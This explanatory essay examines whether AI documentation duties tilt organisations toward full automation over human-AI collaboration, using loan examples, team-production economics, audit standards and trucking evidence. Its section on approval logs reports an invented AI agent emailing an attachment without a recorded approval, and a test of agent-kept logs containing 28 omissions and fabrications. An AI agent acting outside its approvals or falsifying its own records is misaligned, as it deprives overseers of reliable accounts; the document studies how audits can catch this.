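# Does auditability bias AI deployment toward full automation over human collaboration?

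## The claim, its terms and a worked example

Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can later establish, from records or by running a system again, how an organisation reached a decision and who made it. The outsider may be a regulator, a court, a hired auditor or the person affected by the decision. As banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies have moved parts of their decision-making to artificial intelligence (AI), lawmakers have begun to require records from them and from the companies that build the systems. A prominent example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose requirements include a risk management system, technical documentation and archived logs of how the system performed, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). A documentation duty is a legal or supervisory requirement to create, keep or disclose records about an AI system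 or its decisions.

The claim that auditability biases deployment toward full automation concerns a side effect of such duties. If responsibility is easier to trace when a machine handles a whole task than when a person and a machine share it, a duty to document decisions makes sharing more expensive, and organisations may stop sharing. Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. A documentation duty raises evidence costs, meaning what it costs to produce, keep and test the records showing that an organisation decided properly.
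2. It raises them more for work that a person and an AI system share than for work that the system does alone.
3. Organisations respond by changing who does the work.
4. Human oversight of AI gets worse as a result.

No published work appears to state or test the whole chain. The nearest statement is in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey by three American law professors of how existing law already draws people into algorithmic decisions or drives them out. They wrote that where human involvement brings extra regulatory burdens, "regulated entities will automate decisionmaking processes." YouTube, for example, reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because using a human reviewer would raise the expectation of a costly analysis of whether the copying was lawful "fair use". The US National Security Agency reportedly kept people away from surveillance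 material on the theory that sorting by machine is not a "search" under the Constitution. In both cases, a person's involvement triggers a legal duty other than record-keeping, so the claim about auditability also requires that paperwork alone can have the same effect.

Crootof and colleagues also found law having the opposite effect. This supports the main rival to the claim, that law typically leads organizations to keep a person to sign off on decisions. A US statute of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, generally spares medical software from device approval if it supports a health professional who can review its recommendations. The Duke University team behind Sepsis Watch, a system that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked with officials to make sure it qualified. Liability rules can have a similar effect. If blame falls on whoever made the final call, a firm gains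 from having a human in that role, whether or not that human can affect the outcome.

The least controversial part of the chain is that documentation costs money. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. But these figures are for the system as a whole, and many of the costs would arise whether or not a person took part in each decision. The claim depends on a difference in cost between sharing the work with AI and handing it over, which these totals don't measure.

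### Who does what, and who answers for it

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A company that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, a bank that runs the software on loan applications is a deployer, and a bank that builds and runs its own is both. The claim is about deployers, since they choose whether a loan officer takes part. Much of the documentation comes from providers, though, and a bank may notice the cost of producing it only in the price of the software.

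Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, correct it, override it or stop it. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is one of the best-known reasons these arrangements fail. This weakness in human judgement is different from the "bias" in the claim, which is a tilt in an organisation's incentives.

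When a decision causes harm, the standard of liability affects who pays. Under negligence, the injured person must show that someone took less care than the law requires. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, although in product law the injured person must usually still prove that the product had a defect.

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system arrives at its outputs. A bank can log every input to an opaque scoring model, keep the exact version it ran and reproduce any refusal on request, even if nobody at the bank can explain why the model weighs the inputs as it does. The bank cannot re-run a loan officer's decision in this way, and much of the claim's intuitive appeal comes from that difference.

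### One loan decision, handled three ways

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies to a bank for a loan to replace a van, and the bank's AI system estimates a high risk of default.

Under full automation, the system compares its estimate with a cut-off and sends a refusal. People at the bank chose the cut-off and may monitor results across many cases, but the refusal takes effect without anyone deciding the plumber's case.

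Under nominal review, a loan officer formally approves the refusal but has too little time, information or authority to change it. The refusal is one of several hundred the officer handles that day, and the screen shows a score without reasons.

Under collaboration, the officer reads the file alongside the estimate and notices that last year's income was low because the plumber was in hospital for three months. The officer asks for older accounts, runs the system again with a corrected figure and approves a smaller loan. Both the officer and the system do work that could change the outcome.

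In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to draw these distinctions more strictly. They treat the human as an "oracle" that a program consults, and ask whether the answer can alter the program's output. In what they call trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process run or halt it. In endpoint action, the program consults the person once, at the end, and adopts the answer. In involved interaction, the person and program exchange information repeatedly, with no fixed limit. They argue that in this last case it may be impossible to tell whose contribution produced the result, even with complete logs.

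The match with the plumber's case is imperfect because what people do in a workflow can differ from what it permits. A loan officer with full formal power to decide may still just copy the credit score. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lender's heavy reliance on an agency's credit score amounted to a solely automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the lender's set-up as one that looked like endpoint action but was in substance trivial monitoring.

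Any division into three is also coarse. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, lay out 20 degrees of decision authority, ten with a human in charge and ten with an AI in charge. The AI-led degrees run from a human who supplies options, to one who must approve the decision, to one who may veto it, to no human role. They treat the need for audit as a separate dimension of a task, since how much checking a task needs can vary independently of who makes the decision.

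A deployer does not fully control which arrangement it gets. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The slide can happen without any psychological weakness at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses a probability *d* of delegating a task to AI and an effort *s* to spend on checking the result. Let *p*_w be the worker's own chance of success, *p*_a the AI's, and φ(*s*) the chance that checking catches an AI error, after which the worker redoes the task. The overall chance of success is then

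(1 − *d*)·*p*_w + *d*·*p*_a + *d*·(1 − *p*_a)·φ(*s*)·*p*_w.

The worker weighs this against the effort of doing and checking the work. For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in *d*, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, unless the two are exactly tied. A small difference in ability can therefore switch a worker from manual work to delegation, with or without checks. Because the worker doesn't bear the employer's full loss from a mistake, the worker may rationally skip checks the employer would want, so a bank that pays for collaboration may get only nominal review.

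### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, not estimates of what real lenders spend, to show how the steps of the claim fit together. A bank decides 1,000 loan applications. Each error costs 1,000 dollars, and at first the bank pays for all of them.

| Dollars per 1,000 decisions, except errors | Full automation | Nominal review | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 500 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
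| Number of errors | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Cost of errors | 20,000 | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| **Total without documentation** | 20,500 | 21,500 | **18,000** |
| Evidence cost | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total with documentation** | **21,000** | 22,500 | 22,000 |
| **Bank's total if a reviewer's signature lifts 40% of the harm** | 21,000 | **14,900** | 22,000 |

If the bank has no duty to document its decisions, collaboration is the best option. It costs 5,500 dollars more to run than automation but prevents eight errors that would have cost 8,000 dollars in total, a net gain of 2,500 dollars. A reviewer who only signs adds 2,000 dollars in costs and prevents one error. Once the bank must document its decisions, the evidence for collaboration costs 3,500 dollars more than the evidence for automation. This exceeds the 2,500 dollar gain, so the bank automates.

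In general, collaboration remains the better choice as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its extra operating and evidence costs combined. With these figures and no documentation, collaboration beats automation whenever an error costs more than 687.50 dollars. With documentation, the threshold rises to 1,125 dollars. The documentation duty therefore changes the bank's choice only when the cost of an error falls between those two amounts. If an error cost 5,000 dollars, collaboration would still be far better with the same paperwork, unless the law also required much more evidence when more was at stake, as a risk-based law such as the AI Act tends to do.

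Now suppose that the bank escapes 40% of the harm when a reviewer has signed. Under nominal review, its error costs fall from 19,000 dollars to 11,400, which brings the total cost of nominal review down to 14,900. Relief of about 8% would be enough to make nominal review cheaper than automation. Even with no evidence costs, nominal review would still be the cheapest option, at 13,900 dollars against 18,000 for collaboration, so the documentation duty does not drive this result.

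The loan officer in a collaboration also signs, which might bring the bank the same relief. If it does, collaboration costs the bank 13,200 dollars without documentation, slightly less than nominal review. With documentation it costs 17,200 dollars, more than nominal review. The duty to document then moves the bank from collaboration to nominal review, and full automation is not competitive in either case. The claim and its rival can therefore start from the same evidence costs and differ only in how much a signature is worth.

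*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for assuming that collaboration starts out as the cheapest arrangement. In its model, a firm decides how accurate an AI system to pay for. The last steps toward near-perfect accuracy are disproportionately expensive, so the firm often does best to settle for less accuracy and keep people for the rest of the work. Using data on 420 tasks that involve computer vision, the paper estimates that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of such work, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation. When many firms share one system, the best choice moves toward automating most of a task. A bank that buys a standard scoring model from a vendor is closer to this shared case.

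The error counts have weaker support. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports an experiment in which adding a person to an automated decision made people more willing to use it but made the decisions less accurate. If collaboration produced 15 errors instead of 12, it would cost $21,000 before any record-keeping, and the bank would automate for reasons unrelated to audit.

The table also leaves out the legal risk of automation. *When Not to Automate* (2026), which proposes a scoring method for deciding which jobs to leave to people, includes the cost of restoring human review if a later law requires it, capped at €500,000. Sometimes the law rules out full automation. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company accounts, where AI can draft the numbers but only a chartered accountant may certify them. It also argues that a system may be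 unfit to run alone because it cannot provide the auditability that consequential decisions require. If that is common, demands for auditability keep people involved, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

### When a tilt is a bias

In the example, the bank drops collaboration because it is expensive to document, which does not show that the rule is biased. Somebody has to spend hours writing down reasons, storing files and testing them. If applicants and supervisors need to be able to check a decision, the cost of checking is part of the method's cost, and a bank that abandons the method for that reason is responding to a real cost, much as it would to a rise in loan officers' pay. The shift is a distortion only if the rule demands evidence worth less than it costs, or lets harm fall on others.

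The evidence a rule requires can be wasteful. Suppose a record costing 1,000 dollars would give the supervisor all the useful information about the shared decisions, but the rule requires one costing 4,000. Collaboration would cost 19,000 dollars with the cheaper record, but it costs 22,000 with the required one. Automation costs 21,000, so the bank automates, although collaboration would have been the better arrangement without the unnecessary 3,000 dollars of record-keeping.

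Harm that falls on others is harder to see in a company's books. Nominal review costs the bank 14,900 dollars, but the bank escapes another 7,600 dollars of harm, which falls on applicants or the reviewer who signed. Its total cost to everyone is 22,500 dollars, the highest of the three options.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar problem for the economy as a whole. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and cannot fall as fast. It is then rational for firms to deploy unverified systems, because others bear part of the risk. The same problem would arise in the worked example if the bank had to pay for only half of all errors, whoever made them. Automation would then cost it 10,500 dollars and each of the alternatives 12,000, even with no documentation duty. Such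 a duty might even correct the distortion, if the records helped wronged applicants make the bank pay the other half.

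## What a record can prove about a decision shared by a person and an AI

The second link of the claim, that shared work costs more to document than automated work, rests on a problem economists studied long before AI. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) describe two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. It is easy to weigh what they load in a day, but you can't tell from the weight how much each man did. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, in which several people's inputs go into one product that is not a sum of separate parts. They used the term metering for measuring each member's contribution so that pay can match it. When each member's output can't be metered, somebody has to watch the members work. They argued that this job goes to a monitor who keeps whatever is left after paying the team, since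 that stake gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully.

The plumber's loan is team production in this sense. The smaller loan resulted from the system's estimate, the officer's question about last year's income and the older accounts that followed. If the plumber defaults, the bank knows how much it lost but can't tell how much of the loss to attribute to the system and how much to the officer. So the bank, or its auditor, has to look at inputs. The system's inputs are easy to monitor because software can copy them as it runs, while the officer's inputs are attention and judgement, which leave less of a record.

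### Why joint output is not enough

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) showed that being unable to measure each member's contribution weakens incentives even when everyone can see the joint result perfectly. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when other people bear part of the consequences. If team members see only their total output and divide exactly that output among themselves, no sharing rule can give every member a full incentive to work.

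A team of two shows why. Let the members be a loan officer, who chooses how carefully to check files, and the provider of the AI scoring system, which chooses how much to spend on testing and updates. The second member is the provider rather than the AI system because only the provider can slack off to save itself trouble. Suppose each unit of effort by either member adds 10 dollars to the value of a decision, and *e* units cost the member who makes them *e*²/2 dollars. Effort is then worth making until the last unit costs as much as it adds, which happens at 10 units each. At that point the decision is worth 200 dollars, the effort costs each member 50 dollars, and the surplus is 100 dollars.

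If the two split the value equally, an extra unit of effort still adds 10 dollars, but whoever makes it receives only five, so each stops at five units. The value falls to 100 dollars and the surplus to 75. Uneven splits produce a smaller surplus. For example, if the officer receives everything, the officer makes full effort, the provider makes none, and the surplus is 50 dollars.

Bonuses and penalties cannot repair this so long as the two of them divide exactly what they produce. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmström's proof. Suppose a rule did keep both members at 10 units. Either of them could ease off to 9.9 units, which would lower the value from 200 dollars to 199 and save that member about one dollar's worth of effort. To deter this, the rule must reduce that member's share by about a dollar. But a value of 199 looks the same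 whoever caused it, so the rule must reduce each member's share by about a dollar, or two dollars in all. It cannot do that and still pay out the whole value, which has fallen by only one dollar.

The solution is to let someone outside the team withhold money. For example, each member could receive 90 dollars if the value reaches 200 and nothing if it falls short. Easing off would then save a member one dollar but lose them 90, so neither member gains by it. Holmström gave this role to the principal, who employs the team and can run a scheme whose payments don't add up to the output. In lending, that would be the bank. The scheme is harsh, because a careful officer gets nothing when the provider's update fails. It also doesn't guarantee effort, because an officer who expects the provider to do nothing would need 20 units of effort, at a cost of 200 dollars, to earn the 90.

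Later work narrowed the theorem in ways that matter for record-keeping. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that when members dislike risk, a contract that punishes all but one of them after a poor result can sometimes bring full effort without outside money. In a team of two, only one member is punished. *How to share it out* (2017) proves that a rule can pay out exactly what the team produces and still bring efficient effort if pay can also depend on an enforceable statistic about who worked harder. The statistic can be a ranking and need not measure each contribution exactly.

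That last result partly reverses the argument. Holmström's problem arises because nobody can tell the members' contributions apart, so a documentation duty that forces an organisation to separate them, even roughly, makes shared work easier to manage. Full automation has the same problem unless the bank also built the system. When a purchased model wrongly refuses the plumber, the fault may lie in the provider's training data or in the cut-off that the bank chose, and each company has a reason to blame the other.

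### Re-running a program and questioning a person

The strongest reason to expect automated decisions to be easier to trace comes from discrimination law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. People who discriminate may hide their reasons, or may not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine what its designers told it to predict, which data they let it use and how they trained it. The investigator can also test what it would have done if an applicant had differed in some respect. An auditor who suspects that the bank's system penalises self-employment can rerun the plumber's file with only that field changed, then do the same with ten thousand others.

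The same test doesn't work on the loan officer, who remembers the case, knows it is being investigated, and may be sincere but mistaken about what determined the decision. Even if the officer is given a new file that differs in only one field, they have handled hundreds of other files since the original decision, and their judgment may have changed.

Kleinberg and his co-authors described what an algorithm makes possible if rules force organisations to keep the data and the details of how they built the model. In practice that material is often missing, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the instructions given to it, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds or the later processing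 that shaped a particular result. Providers also update or replace the models they host, so a system may behave differently from when the company tested it.

The software provider, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may also each hold some of the missing evidence, while the organisation that used the system must explain the decision. Jankov and Piernot write that this organisation "often does not hold the evidence it needs to do so." A bank in this position cannot re-run the decision to refuse the plumber and may be unable to establish which configuration produced it. The loan officer's part in the decision is then easier to document, because the officer works for the bank and can write down reasons the same day.

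Sharing a decision with a program can also make the person's part more visible than if the person worked alone. When an officer works with a scoring system, the record includes the system's recommendations as well as the officer's approvals and refusals. An auditor can then check which applicants' recommended refusals the officer reversed and which the officer let stand. The comparison is imperfect because the officer may have known things the system didn't, but it gives the auditor a baseline that a list of the officer's decisions alone doesn't provide.

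Re-running the system cannot recover the exchange between the officer and the system. In the plumber's case, an auditor can run the system with the old income figure and with the corrected one, and see how far the correction moved the estimate. But no re-run will show whether the officer would have asked a different applicant for older accounts, or would still have asked the plumber for them had the first estimate been slightly better. This is an example of Chiodo and colleagues' point about involved interaction, that even complete logs may not show whose contribution produced the result.

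### What an approval log leaves open

The person's part in a decision is usually recorded in an approval log, which lists an account name, a time and the item approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines what such a log can establish, using an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. On 6 March the agent sends an attachment to a press address. The agent's own chat interface has logged a confirmation under an employee's account, and the firm's mail gateway has logged the delivery. But the separate server that issues permissions, called grants, has no record of a grant for this email.

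Nobody could check the firm's statement as it was phrased. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Rewritten this way, the firm's claim is that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had already approved a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The press email contradicts that claim, provided the server's log is complete. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't show that a person approved such a grant, because the agent's own interface wrote it and nothing ties it to a grant.

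A claim that every email was approved is much harder to support than to refute. Suppose the agent's log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log can't distinguish these cases and must reach the same verdict in both, so a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. Zhao and colleagues prove from this that support requires a record that the audited party doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's. That record must cover every relevant action. If the policy requires a person to approve specific details, such as the recipient, the record must also show that the person approved them.

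A common safeguard for logs is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it. Editing an entry later breaks the chain, but leaving an event out from the start does not. Zhao and colleagues cite a test with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

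Suppose the bank meets all these conditions, so an independent server holds a complete record of the loan officer's approvals, each tied to a specific file and refusal. An auditor can establish that someone using the officer's login approved the refusal of the plumber's application at 10:42. The auditor still can't establish whether the officer read the file, understood what the score left out, or would have objected to a bad refusal. A log of how long the file stayed on the screen is weak evidence that the officer read it and almost no evidence of the rest. Zhao and colleagues list what the approver understood among the things that can't be established even when every record is present.

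Records of many decisions can show that a reviewer misses most errors, which the record of a single approval cannot. In the worked example, the automated system made 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. If a reviewer had an even chance of objecting to each error, independently of the others, the probability of no objections at all would be about one in a million. An auditor who finds 1,000 approvals, 20 known errors and no overrides can be almost certain that the reviewer was catching far fewer than half of the errors. But someone other than the reviewer must first know which decisions were errors, either by paying for an independent check of a sample or by planting the errors.

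A signature identifies who answers for a decision better than any technical log does. A supervisor who mainly wants a name can trace a signed decision more easily than an automatic refusal, for which the bank would have to work out whether the data, the model or the cut-off failed and who was in charge of each. This supports the rival claim more than the claim that auditability favours full automation, because a nominal reviewer's signature identifies someone just as clearly as that of an officer who spent an hour on the file. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for accountants that requires a responsible human signatory, and leaves it to experiment whether the protocol's safeguards improve judgement.

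### Agents that act alone

Much of the case for machine traceability is based on fixed scoring models, which turn one set of inputs into one number. An AI agent, which plans, uses software tools and takes a series of actions, is much harder to reconstruct, even when no person is involved in the task. The outside world also changes between runs, so an auditor who re-runs an agent that searched the web and emailed a supplier will not get the same search results or the same reply.

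Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the evidence about an agent usually comes from the system under audit. They grade such evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it would survive. An agent's own account of what it did gets a 0. Logs under the provider's control get a 1, since the provider could still alter them. Records get a 2 if an outside witness has fixed them so that any later change would be noticed. Records produced inside protected hardware get a 3, because the hardware also guards against fabricating entries as they are written.

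A record can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements by a company that checks public web addresses and keeps a digital fingerprint of each page. The company excluded 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A fingerprint of part of a page can be genuine, signed and witnessed, and still mislead anyone who assumes it covers the whole page.

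They compare two systems. In their view, a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and raises exceptions without approval between steps needs the full system of graded evidence, while a classifier that scores an application for a person to decide needs only a conventional model audit. The shared arrangement is therefore easier to audit, at least on the machine's side. If a bank replaces a scoring model and a loan officer with an agent that handles the whole application, the record may cover one fewer party but be harder to check.

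People can also strengthen the evidence. An AI system that audits another built on the same underlying model is likely to miss the same faults. If each misses one fault in ten and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults; if their misses coincide perfectly, both miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. By a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from survey sampling, *n* reviewers whose misses have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of AI reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. A person who redoes a check shares none of the AI's components, although people and machines may still miss faults in the same hard cases.

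They also estimate that a typical internal audit of an agent, using a human audit team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would catch 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values for how often the two agents fail together and how often the internal team reports what it finds, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Whatever the exact figure, taking the person out makes a decision easier to reconstruct only if what remains is simple and the organisation has kept the right version of it.

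### Records designed for shared work

An organisation can arrange work so that the record shows what the person and the AI each contributed. The accounting protocol of Huang and colleagues does this by fixing the order of the steps. The accountant records an estimate before seeing any AI output, then sees the AI's answer with links to its sources and checks the evidence. Finally, the accountant records a signed conclusion with reasons for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

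The same order would work for a loan. Suppose the officer first puts the plumber's risk of default at 12%, the system then estimates 30%, and the officer settles on 14%. The officer has moved two of the 18 points toward the system's estimate, and the written reason is the stay in hospital. With a few hundred such records, an auditor can see whether the officer ever moves away from the system's estimate or adopts it each time. This is the kind of rough statistic about contributions that Holmström's team lacked.

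The protocol also breaks a task into units that one party can do and the other can check. One unit is copying the income figure from a set of accounts, which anyone can verify against the source. Another is deciding whether a bad year was a one-off, and whether to accept that answer is a matter of judgement. To the extent that work divides this way, it stops being team production, because each part has its own output. But many tasks don't divide cleanly. When Huang and colleagues had two coders classify 20 constructed accounting cases, the coders agreed on the stage of work in all 20, but agreed that the work was purely informational or purely evaluative in only 12.

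Huang and colleagues' other tests were technical. For example, they compared how well two search methods found the right pages in three banks' annual reports, and checked whether synthetic records kept events in the right order. They have not tested whether accountants judge better under the protocol, and they acknowledge ways it might fail. People may stick to their first estimate despite good advice, and compulsory checking can become a formality, because an officer who must enter a number before seeing the score can enter any number.

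*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by giving their own answer first. People using these interfaces followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the suggestion with a simple explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The experiment used everyday decisions about food and did not examine whether an auditor could use the answers, so it supports having people think first more than it supports relying on the record of their answers.

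Other designs record the workflow as a whole. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, proposes a standing record of what the AI may do on its own, where people review or override it, who handles exceptions, and how much effort goes into checking and repair. In its example, an AI conducts survey interviews and adapts its questions during each one. The researchers record the path of each interview so they can compare the questions people heard with the questionnaire an ethics board approved. Wu, Ziems and colleagues argue that without such a record, a researcher's final sign-off gives little assurance.

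This kind of record would help an auditor see whether the officer handling the plumber's case had the authority and time to change a refusal, which an approval log doesn't show. It would also take less work than detailed notes on every file, because the bank would mostly describe the arrangement once and then log exceptions. Wu and colleagues have not tested it in an organisation. They also warn that audit trails and sign-offs depend on reviewers who are still able to use them. If officers stop practising credit judgement because the system does most of it, their reviews can get worse without the record looking any different.

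For AI agents, Zhao and colleagues recommend that people approve a defined batch of actions through an independent server instead of clicking to approve each one. A batch approval can be as easy to check as a single one, and it takes less of the approver's attention. This is also a proposal. The emails in their case are invented, and they have described but not run an experiment to test the method.

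### On-board computers in trucking

AI is too new to have produced long-run evidence on whether better records would change who does the work, but American trucking offers a precedent. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) studies what happened when trucking companies became able to measure how their drivers drove.

Before the late 1980s, a company knew little about a truck once it left the depot except whether it arrived on time. A driver could go fast, take a long break and still arrive on schedule, but the speed put extra wear on the truck. Because the company couldn't measure how the truck was driven, one remedy was for drivers to own their trucks and so pay for the wear themselves. But a driver who owned the truck could refuse a return load that the company had lined up, and the two sides then had to haggle over it, often far from home.

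Trucking companies measured driving with on-board computers. The simpler ones cost about $500 in 1992 and recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. The more elaborate ones also sent the truck's location to the company and carried short messages. Baker and Hubbard predicted that once companies could check how their employees drove, they would have less need for drivers who owned their trucks, especially on long trips, which gave drivers more opportunity to speed and then rest. They used US census surveys covering about 19,000 trucks in 1987, when almost none had the devices, and about 35,000 in 1992.

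| Share of trucks driven by their owners | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually under 50 miles from base | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership fell at every distance, so the totals alone don't show that computers were the cause. Baker and Hubbard therefore compared narrow segments of the market, such as long-distance food deliveries in refrigerated trucks based in California. Driver ownership fell more in segments that adopted more computers. A rise in adoption from zero to 20% went with an 8% fall in the owners' share overall and a 15% fall on long hauls. By this estimate, computers account for slightly more than a quarter of the total decline. Fuel economy fits the same explanation. It was better in trucks with computers, and the difference was larger for employed drivers than for owners, who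 already had a reason to drive gently.

The evidence has weaknesses. Companies chose where to install the devices, and some of those segments may have been changing for other reasons. The main estimates come from 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler method applied to all 3,676 segments found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Baker and Hubbard expected this, because nearly half of those segments had no owner-drivers in either year, so their share of owner-drivers could not fall.

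The trucking study supports the idea that organisations rearrange work when measurement improves, but it gives less support to the prediction that they turn to machines. In trucking, the human part of the job became measurable, and companies responded by employing the people they could now monitor. The documentation duties in the claim start from the opposite situation, in which the machine is already easy to log and the person is not. If records like those proposed for accountants made an officer's contribution visible at a reasonable price, the trucking precedent suggests that organisations would keep the officer.

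Even in trucking, more data did not always have the same effect. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examines whether shippers used their own trucks or hired an outside carrier. The same dashboard device had functions that monitored driving, which moved hauls toward shippers' own fleets, and functions that helped dispatchers make better use of trucks, which moved hauls toward outside carriers.

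## What it costs to audit people, programs and the two together

The clearest case of a rule that makes automated work cheaper to verify than human work comes from financial auditing. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, the management of a listed company must report each year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must test the controls too. An internal control is a step that prevents or catches errors. For example, a company may require a clerk or accounting software to match a supplier's invoice to the order and the delivery record before the company pays it.

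The current standard for these audits is *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under it, auditors can't conclude that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control directly. They can ask staff what they do, watch them, inspect documents or redo the step. Each of these methods usually gives more evidence than the one before, and asking is never enough by itself.

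An auditor needs more evidence for a riskier control. AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as less risky than one that depends on an individual, as long as the company's general IT controls work. General IT controls cover who can access and change programs and how the computers run.

### Reusing an earlier test

AS 2201 goes further for controls that are entirely automated, which it describes in paragraph B28 as "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure." An auditor can test such a control once, to set a baseline, and rely on that test in later years. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking. Paragraph B29 allows it on two conditions:

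- The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
- The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline test.

The amount of proof the auditor needs for the second condition depends on the circumstances, including how strictly the company controls changes to its programs. According to paragraph B30, a control may also depend on files, tables, data and parameters outside the program. For example, unchanged software can still calculate interest incorrectly if someone has altered the table of rates.

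Under paragraph B31, a control suitable for benchmarking should correspond to a defined program that changes little from one period to the next, and the company should have a reliable report of when it last compiled each program it uses. Under B32, purchased software can be an especially good candidate if changes are very unlikely, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code.

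The baseline also expires, though B33 sets no fixed period. To decide when to test again, the auditor considers the strength of the company's IT controls, any known changes to the programs, the nature and timing of related tests, and the consequences of an error. The auditor also considers whether the business has changed in a way that affects the control. For example, a control designed for a file of positive amounts stops working once the company starts posting credits, which are negative.

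A person's work does not qualify for benchmarking. After a good result an auditor may test a person's control less the next year, but can't skip the test on the ground that the same person is still doing the job. The PCAOB's first standard on internal control explained why. As published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), it warned that an employee who performed well in the past may since have become complacent or distracted. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.)

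### How many decisions an auditor must check

A short calculation shows what testing a person involves. Suppose an auditor will tolerate a loan officer skipping a required check in a share *e* of cases, and wants confidence *c* that the true share is lower. If the officer did skip the check that often, a file picked at random would be in order with probability 1 − *e*. The probability that *n* such files would all be in order is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than 1 − *c*, so that a clean sample would be unlikely if the officer were that careless. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

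*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *e*).

With 95% confidence and a tolerable error rate of 5%, the auditor needs to check 59 files. Lowering the confidence to 90% reduces that to 45. Lowering the tolerable error rate to 1% while keeping 95% confidence has a much larger effect, raising the number to 299.

These numbers apply only if every file in the sample passes. If one fails, the auditor needs 93 files instead of 59 to reach the same conclusion. Even an officer who skips the check in only 1% of cases has a 45% chance of at least one failure in a sample of 59.

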